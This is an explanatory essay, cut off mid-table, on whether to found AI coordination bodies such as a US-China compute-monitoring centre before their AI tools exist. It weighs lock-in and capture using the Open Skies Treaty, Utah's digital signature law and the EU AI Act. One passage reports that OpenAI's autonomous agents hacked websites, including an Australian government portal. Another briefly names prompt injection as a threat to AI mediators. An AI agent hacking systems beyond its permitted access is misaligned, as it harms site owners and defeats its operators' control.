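# The risks of building AI coordination bodies before their tools exist

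## What does it mean to build an AI coordination body before its tools exist, and why do it?

A coordination body is an organisation, standing forum or secretariat through which states or companies make and keep joint commitments. A secretariat is the permanent staff that runs a treaty or organisation between meetings of its members. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a large example of a coordination body, and the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention is a small one. People do almost all the work in these bodies. Diplomats negotiate, lawyers settle disputes, and inspectors handle verification, which means checking whether parties are doing what they agreed to do.

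Coordinating AI means AI systems that help parties reach, check or enforce agreements, for example by mediating, arbitrating or monitoring compliance. Most of these systems are still prototypes or proposals. Pre-building means setting up a body, standard or agreement before the tools it will use are ready. Some advocates favor this so that governments and companies can adopt the systems quickly once they are good enough. Opponents reply that a body designed around an imagined tool will fit the real one badly and will then be hard for its members to change or remove.

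### The tools, and how near they are

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes six tools, roughly in order of how achievable they are with today's technology. Four are directly relevant to agreements between states or companies.

Fast facilitation is the closest to being available. An AI mediator talks briefly and privately with each member of a group of 3 to 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes a statement or a next step. The participants approve or complain, and the system revises its proposal. Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible and cites the Habermas Machine, a 2024 Google DeepMind system that did a version of it with some benefit to participants. Forethought is less sure that current language models can map a live argument accurately. Designers would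 also have to stop participants from getting their way by lying or by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in ordinary text.

In automated negotiation, each party briefs its own AI delegate, which asks questions only when something important comes up and it cannot predict what the party would want. The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator system, which receives private information from each side, keeps it confidential, and searches for deals that everyone would accept. The security that high-stakes negotiations require does not exist today, according to Forethought, and nobody has solved the problem of making a delegate serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing them in the short run. Even with better models, impossibility theorems imply that a party will sometimes do better by misstating its position to the mediator, unless the mediator gives up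 many deals that would benefit both sides. The practical aim is a set of rules under which lying seldom helps.

AI arbitration would begin with a standard clause in a contract. When a dispute arises, the system collects documents and transaction logs, interviews both parties, considers how people with different viewpoints would judge the matter, and issues a reasoned decision, which can trigger payment automatically. A dissatisfied party can pay for a second review, then for human auditors, and can finally go to court. Language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps. Forethought doubts their judgement in high-stakes cases, notes that they lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and considers full provable neutrality out of reach for now.

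Confidential monitoring matters most for agreements between rivals. For example, two organisations, A and B, could jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both A and B, along with how good its access to the data was and how free it was from attempts to distort its conclusions. The auditor's operator deletes A's data. In a more ambitious version, A and B need not trust any operator, because they can confirm for themselves that the hardware runs the agreed program and cannot leak or keep the data.

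Forethought calls this one technologically difficult, since the really useful versions may need very high reliability. Its sketch of a related tool, for overseeing public institutions, helps explain why: an institution that manipulates the data it hands over, perhaps with its own AI, is far harder to check than a cooperative one. A government that wanted to cheat on an arms agreement would be that kind of institution.

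These ratings are informed judgement, not test results, and Forethought marks some of its guesses about early uses as low-confidence. The ordering is still awkward for pre-building, because monitoring between hostile states needs the most elaborate institution and its tool is the furthest off. Facilitation is nearly ready, but it needs little new institution because a group can simply try it. Forethought also warns that people could use confidential tools to fix prices or plot a coup as easily as to support a treaty, so whoever builds them early takes on that risk too.

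### A joint centre, and what its founders could settle in advance

Developers train an AI model by using large amounts of computation to produce it from data. Suppose that the United States and China agree to limit the computation used in any single training run in either country. They set up a joint centre to check compliance. Large data centres in both countries send their records to a secure facility there, where an AI inspector reads them, asks for more where something is missing, and gives both governments one of three answers about each site: within the limit, over the limit, or unable to tell. It discloses nothing else, so neither side's companies lose their secrets.

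On the day the governments sign, no inspector exists that both would trust. If they nonetheless go ahead, they have seven things to settle.

| Part | What the founders decide for the joint centre | Does it depend on the AI inspector? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The centre checks training runs against the limit and reports to both governments | Hardly |
| Membership and voting rules | Two members with equal votes on a governing board | No |
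| Secretariat | A director, lawyers, administrators and engineers | Only for the engineers, whose skills must match the tool |
| Funding | Equal contributions for a fixed number of years | In part, because nobody yet knows what the inspector will cost to run |
| Access rights | Which sites, records and staff the inspector may reach | Heavily |
| Technical specifications | Record formats, secure hardware, accuracy tests | Heavily, unless the founders specify results only |
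| Standby agreement | The condition that brings inspections into force | In part: the founders must be able to describe a good inspector before they have one |

The voting rule needs no technology but has large effects. The founders would probably choose a consensus rule, under which a decision fails if any member present formally objects. With two members, that gives each government a veto over everything the centre does later, including any change to its design.

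Not knowing what the tool will be does the most harm when the founders set access rights. Forethought's auditor reviews all of a party's data and requests anything it finds missing. Giving the inspector a closed list of documents would severely limit such a tool before it arrived. But neither government is likely to grant an inspector it has never seen at work open-ended access to its most valuable companies.

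Technical specifications allow more room. The founders can write a tool-neutral rule, which states the required result but not the technology for achieving it. For example, the rule could require the inspector to catch nine out of ten planted violations in a blind trial, rather than to read server logs in a particular file format. Passing that trial could trigger a standby agreement, whose terms the parties settle in advance and which takes effect only when a stated condition holds. Until an inspector passes, the governments could use an interim arrangement, a temporary agreement that they intend to replace with a permanent one once they have gained experience. Under such an arrangement, human inspectors might visit a few data centres a year.

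### The reasons for starting early

International agreements are slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that states took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and another eight to bring it into force. Agreements take longer when they involve more parties and have more ambitious goals. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's forerunner. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties.

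If Washington and Beijing opened talks on the joint centre in January 2027 and kept to Kyoto's pace, it would start work in 2038. That probably overstates the wait, since two governments need far fewer ratifications than Kyoto did, but other features of the case point towards delay. Cihon and colleagues observe that talks on new technologies go badly when a few states hold clearly unequal stakes, or when information and expertise differ sharply between states or between states and industry. They find both conditions in AI. During the wait, the leading developers and their governments would set the rules in practice by acting first.

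Cihon and colleagues count these lead times against centralised bodies, because technology tends to move faster than such bodies do. Supporters of pre-building can accept the same figures and conclude that if a body needs a decade to set up, its founders should begin a decade ahead. The two sides disagree about whether terms negotiated that far in advance will still fit the tool when it arrives.

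Trust and legal recognition also take time to establish. Parties will not bind themselves to an AI arbitrator for meaningful stakes until they are confident that it is impartial, and its rulings are of little use unless courts enforce them or the contract enforces itself. Forethought treats both difficulties as reasons to start early. It suggests, among other things, running an AI arbitrator in parallel with an ordinary arbitration, with the same information, but counting only the human decision. The joint centre could similarly run a prototype inspector beside human inspectors for several years and compare their findings.

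That argument supports building early less than it seems to. Forethought asks for early prototypes, tests and pilots, none of which requires a permanent body with a board and a budget. People come to trust an inspector largely by watching it work, which they can't do at a centre that doesn't have one. Legal recognition and funding are better reasons to build early. Legislators and courts can start work on recognition while engineers are still developing the tools. On funding, Forethought expects commercial demand to support facilitation, negotiation and arbitration, but says that confidential monitoring may need large upfront investment while its benefits spread widely, so it wants philanthropic and government funding. A centre with an assured budget could pay for the inspector that the market will not supply.

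Another reason to build early is that crises leave no time for design. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says that if a similar incident touched sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Officials who have already agreed on a communication channel, a definition of an incident and a list of contacts can at least begin talking within the hour. None of these requires a coordinating AI, so crises are a strong reason to build early only those parts of a body that don't depend on the tool.

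### Who was asking for such bodies at the end of 2026

Researchers are no longer the only people calling for new institutions. On 23 November 2026 the United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. As a modest start, he proposed agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

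At the close of the summit, Guterres made a milder call to reporters, asking member states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. One year is a third of the time states spent negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, not counting ratification. States can agree on a framework of principles faster than on a binding treaty, but Guterres also wants this one to include every country, and broad membership slowed the trade rounds. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press the request. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the Global South. Any new institutions will join other young bodies, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, and the UN's scientific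 panel on AI.

Washington and Beijing are closer to something like the joint centre, though still a long way from it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and it was due to meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already led a first exchange in September. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November and were preparing for it through their existing trade talks.

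The agenda is about sharing information. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Basic definitions were still open that autumn. An investor AFP consulted before the November summit asked whether the hotline agreement defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. In October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account with ties to the Chinese state broadcaster, listed similar gaps: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how fast, and what happens if one side fails to report.

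Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The two countries' dialogue has named leaders, a calendar and a commitment that it could one day verify, but no agreed means of verifying it.

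### The objection

The strongest version of the case against pre-building comes from Cihon and colleagues, although they were writing about whether AI should have a single central organisation or a patchwork of many. In discussing the brittleness of central organisations, they trace the failures of institutions to the same features that make them worth having. The qualities that give a body political power also make its capture more harmful. They warn that "the regime might break before it bends" because the features that keep it stable may prevent it from adapting to changes its founders did not foresee.

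Lock-in occurs when an early design persists, although a better one exists, because it is too hard to change. Cihon and colleagues point to the International Labour Organization, which struggled to reform its participation and rulemaking processes in the 1990s. They conclude that "locking-in an inadequate structure may pose a fate worse than fragmentation". The danger for the joint centre is that its founders write the rules around an inspector that reads server records, and that those rules remain after engineers find a more reliable method, such as taking readings directly from the chips.

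A body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees, or of one powerful member or supplier, instead of its stated purpose. A central body is easier to capture because lobbyists have only one place to go. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The company that supplies the inspector would be the obvious candidate to capture the joint centre.

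A body can also fail because it is hollow, meaning that it exists on paper but lacks the staff, money or powers to carry out its task. Cihon and colleagues do not use the term, but they describe how negotiators produce such bodies. A central institution must usually either restrict its membership to keep strong powers or give up those powers to gain members. Their example is the Paris climate agreement of 2015, whose negotiators chose a structure with few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left. Governments that want credit for a joint centre could sign the mandate, appoint a director and put off access rights indefinitely.

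Crowding out happens when an existing body makes a better later one less likely. Cihon and colleagues think a flagship AI institution that failed in public could discredit later, better-conceived proposals. One that survived without being effective "may become a blockade against better efforts". Even a successful body can crowd out neighbouring efforts. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules, which Cihon and colleagues cite as evidence of how much power a central body can have.

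The four failures reinforce one another. Founders who guess wrong about the inspector lock in access rights that it cannot use, the centre becomes hollow, and both governments can then answer any better proposal by saying that a centre already exists. Pre-building makes a wrong guess more likely, because founders choose the design when they know least about the tool. Founders who wait might also have better design methods. Forethought sketches one that it calls charter tech, AI that would read a proposed charter, forecast how members will behave under it, and suggest safer rules.

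Some of these arguments are weaker than they first appear. Cihon and colleagues support most of them with a single historical case, which shows that a failure can happen but not how often. They concede that powerful actors can capture a patchwork of bodies too, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. They also say that central institutions are not inherently brittle, and that brittleness depends far more on the details of design. Their remedies include periodic renegotiation, modular expansion, regulation by principle, and sunset clauses, which end a body or rule on a set date unless its members renew it.

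Those remedies have a drawback that Cihon and colleagues leave largely unexplored. If a body's power depends partly on its stability, then rules that make the joint centre easy to rewrite also make it easier to escape. A sunset clause short enough to remove a badly chosen inspector also gives each government a date on which it can let the limit on training lapse without accusing the other of anything.

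## Does building early lock in an obsolete design?

Of the four risks, lock-in is most closely tied to when a body is founded. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why buyers sometimes stay with an inferior technology, and political scientists later applied it to institutions.

### How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why typists still used a keyboard layout from the 1870s. He observed that typists' skills had to match their machines, so offices bought the layout that most typists knew, and learners trained on the layout that most offices owned. Manufacturers could alter a machine cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. August Dvorak offered a rival layout in the 1930s that he claimed was faster, but no office or typist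 had much to gain by switching alone.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed that people can lock in an inferior technology even when each of them chooses sensibly. In his simplest example, technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4. Every ten adoptions raise A's payoff by 1 and B's by 3. The first user picks A, which makes A slightly better for the next user, and everyone after that picks A for the same reason. After a hundred adoptions, A's payoff is 20. If the same hundred people had picked B, its payoff would be 34.

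The imagined joint centre would face the same choice as Arthur's first user. An inspector that reads server records might work passably on opening day, while one that takes readings from the chips might barely work but improve faster with use. Arthur traced self-reinforcement to four causes, and all four would be present if the centre chose server records. The governments would have paid to set up a facility around those records, and the staff would have learned to interpret them. Data-centre operators in both countries would have written their software to one agreed format, so neither country could usefully change it alone. Engineers who expected the format to last would have stopped working on alternatives.

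Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that the pressures toward lock-in are stronger in politics than in markets. A firm with an outdated product loses customers, but a treaty body usually has no competitor, and outsiders struggle to tell how well it performs. Politicians face the difficulties of reform immediately, while the benefits come after they have left office. Founders also deliberately make institutions hard to change, to bind their rivals and successors.

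Amendment rules matter most when somebody gains from the old design. At the joint centre, that could be the company that supplies the record reader or a government that has learned how to hide computation from it. Under a consensus rule, that government could block a new reader by objecting to it, without having to defend the old one in public or win a vote.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed David's example. They found that the US Navy trials favouring Dvorak's layout were badly designed, and that a 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining typists. Their criticism suggests that when a treaty body keeps an old design, that is a failure only if a better one was available and worth switching to.

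Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, applies Pierson's argument to AI governance. She points out that new institutions are difficult to change once set up, that experts cannot agree on how AI will develop, and that governments tend to reach for existing institutions and legal texts when something unexpected happens. Governments may therefore use an ill-fitting body in a crisis it was not designed for. But she also says that deciding not to build has lasting effects, so waiting does not keep every option open.

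### Film cameras under the Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies gives its members the right to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed it in Helsinki in March 1992. It closely parallels an AI inspection agreement, because governments that distrusted one another had to agree on a monitoring instrument and then agree again as instruments improved.

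The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) limits the performance of sensors in Article IV and separately names their recording materials in Article IX. Photographic and video cameras may distinguish objects no less than 30 centimetres apart, infrared line scanners 50 centimetres, and radar 3 metres. Every sensor must be on commercial sale to all members. The recording materials are black-and-white film for still cameras, magnetic tape for video and radar, and either for infrared.

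The Open Skies Treaty's drafters expected sensors to improve. An ordinary amendment needs every member's approval, followed by ratification, so they allowed the Open Skies Consultative Commission, where all members sit, to update the types and capabilities of sensors without a formal amendment. But the commission makes these decisions by consensus.

Commercial aerial cameras began to go digital before the Open Skies Treaty entered into force. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer 2019) dates the shift to 2000, when the company Z/I Imaging presented a large mapping camera. Russia took a long time to ratify the treaty, which took effect in January 2002. During the delay, members made more than 400 trial flights, which trained their crews but also gave them more experience with film.

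In 2005 the treaty's members were still flying with 1960s camera technology and black-and-white film, according to *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), a speech given at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe by the chairman of the treaty's sensor group. The group had been idle for more than seven years, but three of its technical decisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, so once revived it had work it could not put off. It began by allowing DVDs and hard drives, which the chairman said made recording media more than a thousand times cheaper.

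The group started work on digital cameras in 2006 and invited seven manufacturers to present their products in 2008. Its rules were adopted in May 2010. The commission admitted the cameras under the treaty's video category, which did not require film. Russia presented the first digital camera for certification in September 2013 and first used it on a treaty flight, over Poland, in July 2014. That flight came fourteen years after the Z/I camera, eight years after the group started work, and four years after the rules were adopted.

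Part of the delay was careful work that rivals had good reason to want. Orych (2015), in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty*, explains that software can sharpen a digital image, whereas nobody can sharpen a film image beyond what the film recorded. A member could therefore take digital images within the 30-centimetre limit and sharpen them past it after the flight. Polish researchers collected more than 2,000 readings from almost 110 observers to check whether images stitched together from several lenses were sharper along the joins, and found that they were not. The group banned line-scanning cameras, partly because some models could nearly double their resolution and offered no physical way to verify that this function was off.

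Certification created further opportunities for delay. It now has five steps: test flights to find the height at which a camera reaches the limit, technical documents, a demonstration to the other members, a meeting to settle remaining questions, and the certification event. UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor* quotes an American spokesperson as saying that Russia could not use the sensor on treaty flights until all members agreed that it met the treaty's requirements.

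Washington used that power to delay Russia's first digital camera. Spitzer reports that the United States took eight months to sign the camera's certificate because some American agencies suspected that it would gather too much. The officials who prevailed argued that 30-centimetre resolution is equivalent on digital and film cameras. In 2016 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques gave Russia a "significant advantage", although Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* cites State Department and Joint Chiefs officials who considered the sensors within the treaty's scope. In September 2018 the United States again held back its signature, for about two weeks, on a new Russian aircraft with digital sensors. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* reports the official explanation that Washington had needed to consult more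 technical experts.

The consensus rule also let unrelated disputes disrupt technical work. Greece and Turkey disagreed over whether Cyprus could join, and Spitzer says their dispute paralysed the commission from January 2011 to July 2012. This fell within the three-year gap between the adoption of the digital rules and the first certification. It is uncertain how much of that gap the dispute explains, since Russia was also still finishing its camera.

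Cost also slowed the members' switch to digital cameras. Simmons (2010), in *Transition to the Digital Future*, told them that most had no definite plans to go digital, chiefly because of cost. Kodak had already announced the end of two of the three films it made for Open Skies, so the old design was becoming harder to sustain whether or not the members were ready to replace it. The United States had argued for digital cameras since 2005 but did not sign a contract for its own until 2016. By April 2020 the estimated completion date had slipped to February 2021, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet*. The United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in May 2020.

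Until film began to run out, the delay affected members' expenses and reliability more than the information they collected. Film and digital images at 30 centimetres show much the same tanks, and members made more than 1,100 flights between 2002 and March 2016, most of them with film. By the stricter test, this was a mild case of lock-in for most of the delay. The infrared rules fit newer equipment less well. The treaty's drafters had named line scanners, but by 2019 Germany was installing a different kind of thermal camera. It could not be certified until the commission agreed on a procedure for modern devices, and an older decision on line scanners was no longer in force. Expiry dates had pushed members to update their rules in 2005, but this time the lack of a current decision left them no way to approve a usable camera.

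### Utah's digital signatures

Utah's legislators took a bigger risk. In February 1995, the state became the first jurisdiction in the world to adopt a comprehensive law for electronic commerce based on digital signatures, the Deseret News reported the following year in *Utah law making digital waves around world*. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A certification authority, a trusted organisation, confirms whose key it is. The law gave documents signed this way the same force as signed paper.

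According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, Utah was the first state to commit itself to this specific technology through comprehensive legislation. The legislators also required a state agency, the Division of Corporations and Commercial Code, to act as a certification authority. Utah therefore pre-built both a legal rule and an office before many people wanted to use either.

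Other governments copied the design before anyone knew whether it worked. Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked* described Utah's act as a model that states across the country were following. The American Bar Association had drafted a proposal for national legislation based on it, and Canadian provinces and Chile were setting up similar infrastructure.

Customers instead bought things online by typing a card number into a web page, clicking a button to accept the terms, and relying on the card company if something went wrong. The legal scholar Jane Winn argued in *The Emperor's New Clothes* (2001) that hardly anyone was using digital signatures to make contracts. The cryptography worked, and websites used it widely to prove their identity and protect their connections, but Utah's legislators had misjudged who would take the trouble to obtain a certificate.

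The Utah Legislature's *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures, and electronic contracts* (2000) allowed an electronic signature made with any technology to satisfy a law that requires a signature. In the same session, the Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) changed "shall" to "may" in the provision that had required the division to serve as a certification authority, making that role optional. In 2006 the legislature repealed the 1995 Digital Signature Act.

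Besides deleting the chapter, the repeal bill amended twelve other sections of the state code, as listed by the Utah Legislature, and removed from the notary law the electronic acts that depended on digital signatures. This illustrates Pierson's argument on a small scale, since other laws had come to refer to the first one. Still, the obsolete design did limited damage in Utah, because it never stopped anyone from trading by other means. A simple majority could abolish it, and few people had an interest in defending it.

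### The EU AI Act's missing standards and fixed number

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes the opposite approach to Utah's in one part and the same approach in another. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, legislators stated the duties in general terms: manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. They left the technical detail to harmonised standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

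This protects the law from naming an obsolete method, but it makes the law depend on standards that do not exist yet. The European Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. Most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the deadline, and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date covers AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

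The Commission had first proposed something closer to a standby agreement, in which the duties would start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than those two dates. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when the duties will start. But if the standards are delayed again, the EU will have to either amend the law again or apply duties whose details are still unsettled.

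The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer, if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that such thresholds are a poor guide to danger because the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can improve a model considerably after training, for example by giving it more computation when it answers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended thresholds as a first filter. Regulators can measure computation early and easily, then use closer tests to decide which models need which safeguards.

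Even supporters of using a computation threshold as a filter accept that the number will become outdated. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so capable models fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed it with models that are no longer exceptional. The act sets the number in its text but lets the Commission revise it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. No single government can veto the change. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not.

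### Five years between reviews

Members of the Open Skies Treaty hold a review conference every five years, a common interval for treaties. The growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete gives a rough idea of how much an AI tool might change in that time. The evaluation organisation METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that the length doubles every 4.2 months at an 80% success rate. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gives roughly four months.

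If task length doubled every four months, it would double 15 times in the five years between reviews, growing by a factor of about 33,000. A system that could handle a one-hour task at one review would handle a task of about sixteen working years at the next.

The result depends heavily on how fast task length doubles. The factor is about 20,000 if it doubles every 4.2 months, and about 380 if it doubles every seven months, roughly the pace METR found for 2019 to 2025. None of these figures is a forecast, because METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and no one knows whether the trend will hold. The factor also measures the length of tasks rather than the quality of inspection, so an AI system could work on its own for a month and still miss a hidden data centre or accept a forged log.

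Even the slowest of these rates is too fast for the procedures the Open Skies members used. At the faster pace, two doublings would fit into the eight months that Washington spent on one Russian camera. A joint centre that certified each version of its inspector the way Open Skies members certified cameras would usually be running an old version. Faster approval would carry its own danger, because the same progress would help a government fabricate records, and an inspector that passed its trial two years earlier might no longer catch the forgeries.

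### Where the founders write the specification

Supporters of building early have a good reply. If brittleness depends mostly on design, as Cihon and colleagues hold, then lock-in depends much more on where founders write a specification and how their successors can amend it than on when the body is founded.

Open Skies is strong evidence for specifying performance rather than technology, because its drafters did both on the same day. The 30-centimetre resolution limit carried over unchanged from film to digital cameras, and American officials used it to end the eight-month delay, but the reference to film had to be worked around. The decision to exempt sensor updates from ratification also looks wise, given that the original treaty took almost ten years to enter into force. The nuclear test ban treaty took the opposite approach and listed its monitoring stations in the text.

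The reply is less convincing on vetoes. The Open Skies drafters provided a light procedure and wrote much of the specification in terms of results, yet the first digital flight still came eight years after work began. Rivals had to agree that each particular device met the limit, so they could object again every time. Utah's legislators made a worse drafting choice but had less trouble, since they could repeal it by majority vote and merchants could ignore it in the meantime. The joint centre would resemble Open Skies in this respect, since each of its two members would have a veto and there would be no other inspector to turn to.

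When a body is founded also affects whether its rules can be drafted well. The Open Skies negotiators could set a limit in centimetres because air forces had decades of experience measuring aerial photographs. Governments that founded the joint centre in 2027 could require an inspector to catch nine out of ten planted violations, but they would have little experience of which violations to plant or how a determined cheat would behave. If the test is poor, even a tool-neutral rule would lock it in. Early founders would do better to agree on who may revise the test, and how quickly, than to settle its details.

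These three cases are well known because law and technology conflicted in them, so they can't show how often early bodies get stuck with obsolete designs. They suggest that founders can avoid much of the damage by keeping specifications out of treaties and statutes. Technical committees then set the specifications, and the companies that make the tools usually know more than the officials on those committees.

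## Is a body built early easier to capture?

Companies that know more than the officials who oversee them can influence a body's decisions in their favour. Economists and political scientists learned how this happens by studying national regulators of railways, airlines and drugs. Most of their findings apply to any body that oversees an industry, but companies could also influence an AI inspector in a way that railway regulators never had to consider.

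### How companies win over their overseers

In the best-known account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but later writers associated it with him.

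Stigler began by asking who has the most at stake in a regulation. American quotas on imported oil cost the country $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, but each household lost too little to make it worth learning how the quotas worked. Refiners gained a great deal, so they lobbied for the quotas. A politician who refused such favours to ten industries would face ten well-funded campaigns and win few grateful voters. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains.

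*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes other routes to capture. A company can offer an official a future job or threaten political or legal retaliation. Officials who deal with the same companies for years may come to see problems as the companies do, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Reliance on companies for information has a similar effect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to those who have it, which in AI often means the dominant companies. A body short of money may accept staff whose salaries the industry pays.

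Stigler mostly expected captured regulators to adopt strict rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. The imagined joint centre could fail in either way, with inspections that cost so much that only the largest developers could afford them, or inspections so lax that they never found anyone over the limit.

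### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far too easily. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected the commission to favour the railroads more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have long quoted as evidence of capture, shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted.

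This definition of capture has three parts, and each needs evidence. Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to dispute. They must show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that companies gained isn't enough, because they can gain from mistakes, from coincidence or from rules that also serve the public.

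The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls this an exceptionally demanding definition. Carpenter and Moss doubt that even the closest case, the American airline regulator of the 1970s, fully meets it. They accept that they will miss some real cases. They worry that people who find capture everywhere tend to recommend abolishing the regulator, even though most capture is probably weak, meaning that the regulation still does more good than having none. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it completely.

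The standard is especially hard to apply to a new body, because companies that influence a body at its founding leave less evidence than those that influence it later. Suppose the joint centre requires its inspector to catch nine out of ten planted violations, and the supplier then persuades the board to accept seven. An investigator could compare the two figures and look for records of the lobbying. If the board instead accepts seven from the start because the supplier's engineers say no system can do better, there is no change to investigate, and without other inspectors to compare, nobody can tell whether the engineers were right.

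### How AI companies have influenced policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for these pressures in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when no regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

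| Channel | Interviews that named it | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the United States a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings for officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs and supplying the computation they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
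| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside critics as people who have never built anything |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and hosting events with news outlets |

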